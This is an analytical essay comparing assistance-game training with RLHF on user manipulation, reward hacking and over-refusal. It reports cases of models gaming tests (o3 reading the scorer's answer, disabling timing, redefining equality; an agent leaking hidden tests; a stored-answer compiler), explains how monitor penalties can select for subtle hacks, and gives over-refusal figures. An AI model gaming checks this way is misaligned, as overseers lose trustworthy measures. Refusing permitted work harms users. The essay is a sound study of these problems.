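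One theorem shows that, for noisily rational people and a sufficiently long horizon, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of their average reward. But the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state they could reach. This assumption doesn't fit someone who asks for a letter, because they value very few of the texts that an assistant could help them write. Increasing empowerment is also the wrong aim when a person wants fewer options, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests.

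### No credit for changing the person

A designer could instead leave the goal in place and remove the reward for influencing the human. Carey and Everitt analyse a method called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid do(H=0)]$$

where $H=1$ means that the human lets the assistant continue and $H=0$ means that they tell it to shut down. $R^N$ is the reward for the normal task and $R^S$ the reward for shutting down. The notation $do$ means that the calculation sets the instruction directly, as if nothing the assistant did could affect it. The assistant therefore prepares for both instructions and gains nothing by making either more likely.

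The assistant also has no reason to avoid influencing the human by accident. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulation earns the assistant a little extra reward for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Half the operators want a shutdown, and manipulation stops half of these from asking for one. The assistant obeys every instruction, but it keeps running for the operators who wanted a shutdown and didn't ask, at a loss of 4 to each of them. On average, the operators would have been better off if it had always shut down.

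Banning influence would prevent this, but it would often leave the assistant with nothing to do, as would the objective that allows no influence on Bob. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions score changes to their own preferences. Alice could then say that she welcomed arguments about nutrition but didn't want an assistant to wear down her resolve. This seems the most promising answer for assistance games because it makes the user's wishes about influence part of $\theta$. It still doesn't settle what the assistant should do if those wishes change too.

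### Short horizons in RLHF

RLHF on single answers limits how far an assistant learns to plan its influence on a person. Suppose an assistant could win Bob over only with several messages, the first of which he would dislike. RLHF on single answers would penalise that first message and give it no credit for his later enthusiasm. An assistant trained on whole conversations could learn to accept the early penalty. Carroll and colleagues study a class of cases with two versions of a person. They prove that if each step is scored by the person as they are at that step, and the changed person gives higher scores on average, then influence is always rewarded over a long enough horizon.

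But the evaluator in RLHF scores the answer after reading it, so if the answer changes their mind, they score it with their mind changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare RLHF both to looking one step ahead and to letting the final self judge. They interpret flattery, unwarranted authority and hidden information as ways to win over the evaluator within one answer. An assistant can learn these methods by trial and error during training, without planning them, as when the chatbots of Williams and colleagues learned which users rewarded harmful encouragement.

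A system with a short horizon can also fail to account for the later harm its influence does. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait brings more reward now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead learns to avoid it. But a longer horizon doesn't help if the objective is still engagement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that social media algorithms with long-term engagement objectives learn to make people's clicks more predictable.

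RLHF can also have long-term effects that no single training episode includes. If an assistant changes what its users like, and the developer then collects new comparisons from those users, the next reward model will score what they now like more highly.

Assistance-game training rewards whole conversations, so it gives an assistant more opportunity to learn to plan ways to influence what the user wants. Scoring the assistant against the original task description removes most of the incentive to do this. If developers instead scored it on the simulated user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, it would have many turns to change what satisfies the user. That could encourage more manipulation than RLHF on single answers does.

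## Reward hacking

An assistant can hack a reward model that developers have fitted to people's ratings, as in RLHF, or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program. Much of the reward hacking that researchers have reported since 2025 exploits automatic checks, so it doesn't depend on flaws in human feedback. Training an assistant by an assistance game also requires a reward. The recipe for language models takes that reward from tests or a judge, which the assistant might exploit too.

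### Optimising a fitted reward too far

When Bai and colleagues trained an assistant on one reward model and checked it with another, the two scores eventually diverged. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much worse answers become when this happens. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to score the results.

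The large model's score, which counts as the truth here, rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. If an assistant writes $n$ answers and the small model picks the best, the true score follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the assistant's usual ones, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of selection and $\beta$ the damage from too much of it. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The true score then peaks at 1.0, when the small model picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives only 0.66. Reinforcement learning produces a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the bracket.

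The large model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so by definition its labels contained no mistakes. The fall therefore came from differences between the evaluator and the fitted copy, not from a careless or gullible evaluator. Simple random errors in the copy can't explain it, because Gao and colleagues prove that with well-behaved random errors, the true score would rise more slowly than the copy's score but would not fall. The copy probably overrated some features consistently, and optimisation selected for them. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

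Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. These methods tend to overrate answer length, but correcting for it didn't solve the problem. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a simulated evaluator with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of preference data to the formula, which then explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

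An ideal assistance solver would not over-optimise in this way, because it maximises the true reward averaged over its beliefs about what that reward is. Given only the comparisons, it would consider every reward function that fits them, and would give a low value to an answer that scored well under one and badly under the rest. A trained assistance policy lacks this protection if it is scored by a network fitted to human labels.

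### Cheating on tests

The clearest early examples of the second kind of hacking come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 automatically scored programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that timed the calculation. In another, it redefined what "equal" meant, so that any answer matched the correct one.

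These hacks occurred in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. It cheated in every run of one of those tasks. People attempting the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

A year later, cheating made it hard to measure a model's ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with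 the same software.

Neither post shows which stage of training led the models to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, come closer by comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. All four later models were trained on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards.

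The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of automatic rewards, because some of the later models had also trained with reward models, and one had trained with DPO. Some of the earlier models were too weak to complete the harder tasks, so they had less opportunity to cheat. But cheating rose much more in coding, which suggests that the tests were responsible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that handled only the cases being tested partly because its training had rewarded this.

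The effects may spread beyond code. In one non-coding setting, a customer-service agent could withhold its rating link from angry customers, and the average rate of exploitation rose in seven of the eight settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, linking exploitable rewards to sabotage and deception. No one has counted what share of all reward hacking comes from automatic checks, and the published cases overrepresent code, where cheating is easiest to prove. METR suggests that more RLHF-type training, in more varied situations, could conceivably stop models from exploiting automatic scores, but it also expects them to learn to persuade whatever judge replaces the software.

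### Reading a stated reward as evidence

The theory of assistance games offers a different response to a flawed objective, treating it as a clue to what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards written by hand. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise because Alice never considered it.

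A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight across. Inverse reward design instead assumes that Alice chose a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \tilde w,\tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the reward Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the reward she really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the environment she expected. The route is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ gives its features, such as the number of grass squares. The expectation is the average true value of the routes that the written reward would produce in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

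Suppose the robot initially gives a 70% chance that lava is harmless and a 30% chance that crossing it loses the robot 10 points. Alice's reward is strong evidence about grass, but there was no lava in $\tilde M$, so she would have written the same reward in either case, and the probabilities stay at 70% and 30%. Suppose also that the robot loses 1 point for each step and 1 point for asking Alice, and that the route across the lava takes 6 steps and the route around it takes 10.

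| What the robot does | Cost if lava is harmless (70%) | Cost if lava is harmful (30%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the lava | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| Goes around | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asks Alice, then takes the better route | 7 | 11 | 8.2 |

A robot that minimises the average cost still crosses the lava if it can't ask, because it rates the lava as probably harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot prepare for the worst case. It goes around, because crossing could cost 16 and going around always costs 10. But such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. In this example it wouldn't ask Alice either, because asking could cost 11. An ideal assistance solver would ask, because it minimises the average cost and is free to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

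Another experiment was closer to reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, depending on which sensor the reward relied on. Alice's reward left the inverse reward design robot uncertain which sensor to trust, so it went to the real target, where both agreed. The method worked reliably when the robot could recognise each type of terrain, and less well when it first had to classify what it saw. It also fails if the robot's set of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one.

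### The compiler that only looked up answers

The same reasoning applies to code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, one of which was to write a compiler for the programming language C. Each task came with a written specification and a set of tests that the agents could see. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. A search procedure had the agent produce many versions and kept the one that passed the most visible tests.

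| Version of the compiler | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine attempt of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A 2,900-line table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |

The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. The search procedure selected this table over the genuine attempt.

Suppose an assistance solver must choose between the two versions. Each version is worth its pass rate on the held-out tests if the user wants a working compiler, or its pass rate on the visible tests if the user only wants those to pass. A user who expected an honest attempt would supply the same visible tests with either goal, just as Alice would have written the same reward whether or not lava was harmful. The tests therefore don't make the second goal more likely, and the solver would choose the table only if it already gave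 that goal a probability above 49%. Few users would want such a table, so the solver would keep the genuine attempt.

But it isn't clear that current models cheat because they misunderstand the goal. After o3 planned to copy the answer from the scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. A model that can already state the user's intention doesn't need help inferring it. An ideal solver of an assistance game infers the goal and chooses the action that serves it best, but a trained model has to be rewarded for choosing that action. The reward used in training therefore matters more than the inference.

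### What hidden tests can catch

Laidlaw and colleagues propose hidden tests for coding. In the compiler example, these would reverse the ranking, giving the genuine attempt 43% and the table zero, because the assistant can store the answers only if it knows the tests. This is the strongest argument for the recipe on reward hacking.

Hidden tests are much less effective at catching code that is mostly right. If a program gives the wrong result on 10% of inputs, the chance that it passes $k$ tests chosen independently at random is $0.9^k$.

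| Number of hidden tests | Passes if wrong on 10% of inputs | Passes if wrong on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 3,000 | practically never | 5% |

Fifty tests are enough for the first program. The second might be a payroll program that fails only for people hired on 29 February. Random tests would usually miss that bug, but a tester who thought to check leap years would need only one test to find it.

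It also matters whether the tests change between attempts. If the developer draws five new tests each time, a program that is wrong on 10% of inputs earns an average reward of 0.59 and a correct one earns 1, so training favours the correct one. If the developer keeps the same five tests for a task, there is a 59% chance that they all miss the fault, and the faulty program then earns full reward every time.

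Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such gaps make trained models worse. One group of small models trained on 250 short programming tasks with about three tests each, and another trained on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests each. In the main experiment, the first group's rewards were inflated by about 8 percentage points. Roughly half of the programs behind this inflation were wrong, and the rest had failed the larger set of tests for other reasons. But on new tasks, the first group scored only 0.2 points lower than the second, and the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow during training.

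One likely reason is that a faulty program that passes gets no more reward than a correct one, so training favors faulty programs only if correct ones are harder to write. The tasks in the experiment were short, so the models could often write correct programs. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap between results on visible and held-out tests grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and most of these gaps didn't come from deliberate cheating. Typically the agent had built each feature separately, and the features failed when a test combined them. Showing the agent harder tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

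Hidden tests also work only if the assistant can't find out what they contain. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A developer can make this harder by running the tests on a separate machine and returning only a score. Even then, each score reveals a little about the tests, and an assistant that trains on the same task thousands of times may learn what passes.

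### Learning the goal or the judge

Many goals, such as writing a good letter or a fair summary, have no tests, so the recipe uses a language model's score in place of the true reward $R$. Shah's concern about programs that behave alike but reason differently applies here too, and errors in the score make the problem worse. Where the score is accurate, a program that has learned what scores well gets the same reward as one that serves the user, and where the score is wrong, the first program gets a higher one.

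Even a rare mistake by the judge can have a large effect. Suppose 0.1% of an assistant's answers use a trick that makes the judge score them 0.3 higher than honest answers. Under the formula Shapira and colleagues used for RLHF, with $\beta=0.05$, training multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^6$, or about 400, and the assistant then uses it 29% of the time. Training amplifies the trick because the judge scores it above honest answers, whereas a test that merely missed the fault would score them the same.

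The evidence on how well language models detect cheating is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite two benchmarks. On EvilGenie, language-model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did, but on TRACE, GPT-5.2 found only 63% of the hacks. Zhang cites research showing that stronger models make mistakes that are harder for a checker to detect. This is a problem for Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that an equally capable judge would reduce the incentive to deceive, because a judge built from the same model as the assistant may share its blind spots.

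Penalising the assistant whenever a monitor catches it cheating is also risky. Suppose a hack that the monitor catches scores 0, an honest attempt scores 0.6, and a hack that the monitor misses scores 1. If the monitor catches 90% of crude hacks and 20% of subtle ones, crude hacks earn 0.1 on average and subtle ones earn 0.8. Training then removes the crude hacks and encourages the subtle ones. METR warns of this effect and suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring so developers can fix them.

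A defender of assistance games can answer that hiding the goal makes the judge harder to exploit. An assistant that doesn't know the task description can't tailor its work to the exact wording, just as it can't store answers to tests it hasn't seen. It can still use only tricks that work for any goal, such as redefining "equal" or confidently claiming that everything has been checked. Developers can remove many of these by isolating the scoring program and having the judge ignore the assistant's claims about its own work. Because each goal is written down, unlike the user's goal in ordinary RLHF, developers can also have people check a sample of results against it and measure how often the judge is wrong.

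This is a good answer, but most of its protection comes from separating the assistant from the scoring, which developers could also do in ordinary training on tests. The hidden goal adds most when a request leaves something out. If a user asks for a program that sorts customer records and doesn't mention that some names are missing, tests based on the request may never include a missing name. A judge given the program's intended use can penalise the assistant for not asking about missing names.

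If $\theta$ includes everything the user cares about, an ideal assistance solver would not hack its reward, because there is no separate score to exploit. A trained policy would probably store fewer answers and exploit fewer gaps in the wording of requests, but it would still have a reason to deceive a weak judge. A company that replaced RLHF with an assistance game but kept its separate training on visible tests would probably still have had models that cheat on tests.

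## Refusing harmless requests, and when to ask instead

Over-refusal covers two mistakes. The first is misreading a request whose answer couldn't hurt anyone, as when an assistant won't explain how to kill a frozen program. The second is refusing a request the assistant understands because it can't tell who is asking, as when it won't tell a locked-out homeowner how to open the front door in case the homeowner is a burglar. Leading models now rarely make the first mistake on the standard tests, and their developers achieved this without assistance games. The second is hard to avoid under any design, because a few of the people who ask do mean harm.

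### Measuring over-refusal

The early tests mainly measured how often models misread harmless prompts as harmful. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words in a harmless sense, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, has harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones more closely. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both tests on 21 models whose weights are public. On OR-Bench, individual models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless prompts. One model, Llama-3-8B, declined to help create a website for debating contentious topics.

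Commercial models do much better on the older test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six of them the same 7,664 test prompts in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts to which each model wrote a refusal. The first three columns cover prompts that their compilers consider harmless, and the last covers harmful prompts.

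| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

Models now rarely refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest, but every model still refuses some in the newer sets, which were written to provoke refusals. These refusals are mostly not due to chance. When Jordan repeated each refused harmless prompt four more times, no model gave a mixture of answers and refusals on more than 15% of them, although looser ways of counting raise that to about a third.

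The figures for Opus 5 include only the 790 prompts that the model itself refused. Anthropic's classifier, a separate program that can stop a request before the model has finished answering, blocked another 794. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of all refusals. Changing how Anthropic trained the assistant, whether by RLHF or by an assistance game, would not have removed the classifier's refusals.

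### Better judgement or more caution

A model can refuse fewer harmless requests because it distinguishes them better from harmful ones, or simply because it refuses less of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones, then

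$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower $c$ means that it is readier to refuse.

They gave 13 models various system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Differences between models explained most of the variation in $d'$, and the instructions mainly changed $c$. On average, $c$ was 0.55 when the instructions put answering first and 0.30 when they put refusing first. If $d'$ is 2.4 in both cases, switching from answering first to refusing first raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to almost 7%. Most of the evidence comes from ten open models, because the three leading commercial ones were each tested on at most 30 requests.

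This distinction may explain a disagreement about whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 leading systems in which safer models refused far more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. If models judge requests about equally well but differ in caution, the more cautious ones will refuse more requests of both kinds. If they differ a lot in judgement, as small open models do, some will make fewer errors of both kinds than others. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and still complied with 11.7%.

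So a developer who wants less over-refusal without more harm has to improve $d'$. An assistance game would help to the extent that it gave the assistant better evidence about what the user is trying to do.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of correct refusals

OpenAI changed its training in 2025 so that the reward no longer depended on whether the assistant had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the earlier training using an example about fireworks. OpenAI's model o3 answered in full when asked in technical language for the battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information in blunter words. It had been trained to answer or refuse based on the intent a request seemed to show, so a small change in wording was enough to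 change its response.

The new method, called safe completion, scores the answer instead. One reward model gives it a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on a written policy, and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

An assistant can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining its refusal and suggesting something safer. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work, which the policy allows the assistant to answer only in general terms. A detailed guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.2. An overview might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, for a reward of only 0.1. On a plainly harmless question, a full answer gets a reward of 1, so a refusal loses nearly all of it.

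OpenAI compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. Outside reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 requests that touched on illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and called the rest ties. Reviewers also preferred GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, to o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

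This is weaker evidence about over-refusal than it looks. When Yuan and colleagues used a model to grade answers by type of request, safe completion improved helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for benign ones. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing bare refusals of malicious requests with more polite and informative ones. The main comparisons also measured helpfulness, not how often each model refused harmless requests.

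Safe completion shows that developers could change refusals a great deal within an ordinary pipeline of reward models and reinforcement learning. Other groups have moved the same way, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. In safe completion, as in an assistance game, the reward depends on what the answer does, but there is no hidden user goal for the assistant to infer. A licensed fireworks technician and a vandal who word their requests the same way get the same overview, even if the technician needs the details.

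### Answering, refusing or asking

An assistance solver would weigh the purposes a user might have. Suppose someone asks how to open a particular model of lock without the key, and 2% of the people who send this message are burglars. A full answer is worth 1 if the user is honest and costs 20 if they are not. Refusing is worth 0. Answering is therefore worth

$$0.98\times1-0.02\times20=0.58$$

and the solver answers. If the lock were on a pharmacy's drug cabinet and the harm were 100, answering would be worth $0.98-2$, or −1.02, and the solver would refuse. The decision changes when the harm reaches 49.

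The solver could also ask what the user needs the information for. If everyone replied truthfully, it would help the harmless users and refuse the rest, which is worth 0.98 minus the penalty for asking, or 0.88 with the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier examples. If burglars lie, every reply sounds innocent and the chance of harm is still 2%, so the question wastes the user's time without changing what the solver does.

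| What the solver does | Harm of 20 | Harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in full | 0.58 | −1.02 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and everyone tells the truth | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Asks, and harmful users lie | 0.48 | −0.10 |

When harmful users lie about the drug cabinet, the solver refuses everyone who asks, even though 98% of them are honest. A benchmark that labelled the request harmless would count this as over-refusal, but refusing is the best response to a correct human model. So even an ideal assistance solver would turn away some honest users when the possible harm is large and it cannot tell them from harmful ones. It would still explain how to kill a frozen program without asking any questions first, because the explanation does no harm whatever the user's purpose.

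Safe completion can be added to the same calculation as another action. Suppose an overview of how such locks work is worth 0.7 to an honest user and gives a burglar a twentieth of the help that a full answer would. Its expected value is then 0.67 if giving a burglar the full answer does 20 units of harm, and 0.59 if it does 100. In both cases the overview is better than answering in full or refusing, and it doesn't depend on users telling the truth. OpenAI's method may therefore achieve a good part of what an assistance solver could on requests like this. The overview is worth much less if honest users need the same details that make the full answer dangerous.

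### Users who are not on the same side

The calculation above counted harm to the burglar's victims. The standard assistance game does not do this by itself, because its shared reward includes only what the user wants. Suppose a burglar values the answer at 5. An assistant that counted only its users' interests would value answering at $0.98\times1+0.02\times5=1.08$, so it would never refuse a harmless request, but it would also help every burglar who asked.

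A designer therefore has to include harm to other people in the reward. One way is to give the game several principals, meaning people whose interests the assistant must serve. If the victim loses 25 and the burglar's gain of 5 also counts, the net harm is the 20 used above. Definitions of the game for language models don't usually include several principals. The game in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) allows for goals that the user revises during a conversation, but it has only one human.

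Adding the victim means somebody has to decide how much each person's losses count, and that decision can cause over-refusal on its own. If the true harm is 20 and the designer sets it at 100, the solver refuses everyone and gives up 0.58 per request. Developers face the same choice when they write the safety policy behind $s$, so using an assistance game doesn't avoid it.

The second problem is that the burglar and the assistant no longer want the same thing. Earlier examples relied on users who had every reason to be understood, like the person making paperclips and staples. A burglar gains by sending a false signal. How much a question helps then depends on how many harmful users lie. If a share $\lambda$ of them do, asking about the drug cabinet is worth

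$$0.98-0.02\times100\,\lambda-0.1=0.88-2\lambda$$

provided the assistant answers everyone who gives an innocent reason. This beats refusing only if fewer than 44% of harmful users lie, and it beats giving the overview only if fewer than about 15% do. Once people learn that the assistant asks, and which replies it accepts, most of those who mean harm will presumably lie.

Current models already seem to help less when users give such explanations. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 failed to help properly with 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as well as refusals, and with 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. The rate was 21.8% when the student mentioned being authorised or on the defending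 team, and 11.6% otherwise. The statement itself probably caused much of this difference, since the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed it from the same requests. Some of the difference may also arise because students mentioned it mainly for the more alarming tasks.

An assistance solver could do the same thing for a good reason. Suppose 30% of harmful users claim to have permission and 10% of honest users do. A claim of permission then raises the chance of harm from 2% to

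$$\frac{0.02\times0.3}{0.02\times0.3+0.98\times0.1}\approx5.8\%$$

With a harm of 20, answering is worthwhile only if the probability that the user is harmful is below about 4.8%. Mentioning permission raises the probability above that, so the solver refuses an honest user who explains the situation. If honest users were as likely as harmful ones to mention permission, the claim would not change the probability. The solver therefore requires estimates of how often each group makes such claims, which are hard to get because harmful users don't identify themselves in the records.

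Evidence from outside the conversation avoids the problem. Campbell and colleagues point out that in real security work, authorisation is explicit and auditable. If a company checked that an account belonged to a registered defender, attackers could not get help just by saying the right words, and the check would restore most of the value of a truthful answer. It would be equally useful to an assistant trained by RLHF.

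### Whether assistants ask when they should

Where users do cooperate, asking at the right time can help a great deal. The most direct evidence comes from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, applies the theory of assistance games to an existing language model while it is running, without any further training. At each turn it goes through these steps:

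1. The language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and estimates how good its next action would be after that reply.
3. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of asking and replying, is better than acting immediately. Otherwise it acts.

This is the comparison of $V_{\text{ask}}$ with $V_{\text{act}}$ that the case for assistance games rests on, with a language model supplying the estimates.

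One test involved cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Part of its lead over the fine-tuned model came from examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied about 50%.

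The other test used ambiguous factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ordinary reasoning agents on it, which can think at length before they reply but have no explicit rule for when to ask. As the researchers raised the reasoning effort, these agents asked fewer clarifying questions, and their answers did not consistently improve. The agents seem to have used the extra thinking to answer whichever version of the question they had assumed.

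REVOIR also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because acting and being corrected was often as good as asking first. An honest user can correct an unnecessary refusal by objecting and explaining, but no correction can take back instructions that a burglar has already read.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* that models are poor at working out what a vague user wants. A simulated user might start by saying "I need something to keep him busy" when the goal was a particular toy excavator. The model could talk to the user for up to 15 turns and then had to pick the right task from 15 candidates. Fourteen models did so 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding, while people managed 48%. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so these may not be their best results. GPT-5.4 typically started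 work within about two turns. One small model talked for at least six turns on average but chose the right product only 16% of the time, so more conversation did not guarantee success.

Dai and colleagues improved that small model by training it with a reward that rose as it ranked the hidden task higher and fell slightly with every turn. It still did worse than people. Wu and colleagues had earlier taken the same approach with CollabLLM, a model they trained on simulated conversations. Such training usually fixes the penalty for taking up the user's time. REVOIR lets a developer adjust that penalty, so the same model could ask more questions before deleting files than before suggesting a recipe.

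REVOIR also partly answers Shah's doubt that training can determine how a network reasons. Its designers specify the decision rule directly, although the network still supplies the beliefs and values the rule uses. If this approach keeps working, a developer could get some of the benefit of assistance games by adding a decision procedure to a model trained with RLHF.

None of these studies tested refusal. They measured what assistants do when a request is ambiguous, and their simulated users had legitimate goals and answered questions according to those goals, as in the row of the table where everyone tells the truth. The closest evidence on refusals comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth, and it is discouraging. When they instructed models to ask about unclear intent, the models separated safe from unsafe requests slightly worse than when told to answer directly ($d'$ of 2.28 against 2.46). The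 instruction covered only one reply, so the models never got to use a user's answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth add that standard tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal, which would make an assistant that asked sensibly look worse than it was.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' recipe, the assistant trains with simulated users, who each have a task for it to complete. If all the tasks are legitimate, the assistant never learns to refuse, so the developers have to add harmful users. Suppose they make 20% of users harmful to give the assistant enough practice. With a harm of 20, answering is then worth $0.8-4$, or −3.2, so the assistant learns to refuse. But if only 2% of real users are harmful, it should answer those same requests. The developers could correct for this by giving each simulated harmful user less weight in the reward, but they would need to know roughly what share of real users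 are harmful. They would also have to make the simulated harmful users lie as well as real ones do, or the assistant would learn to trust any innocent explanation.

I would expect such a policy to ask better questions about unclear but innocent requests than RLHF on single answers does.
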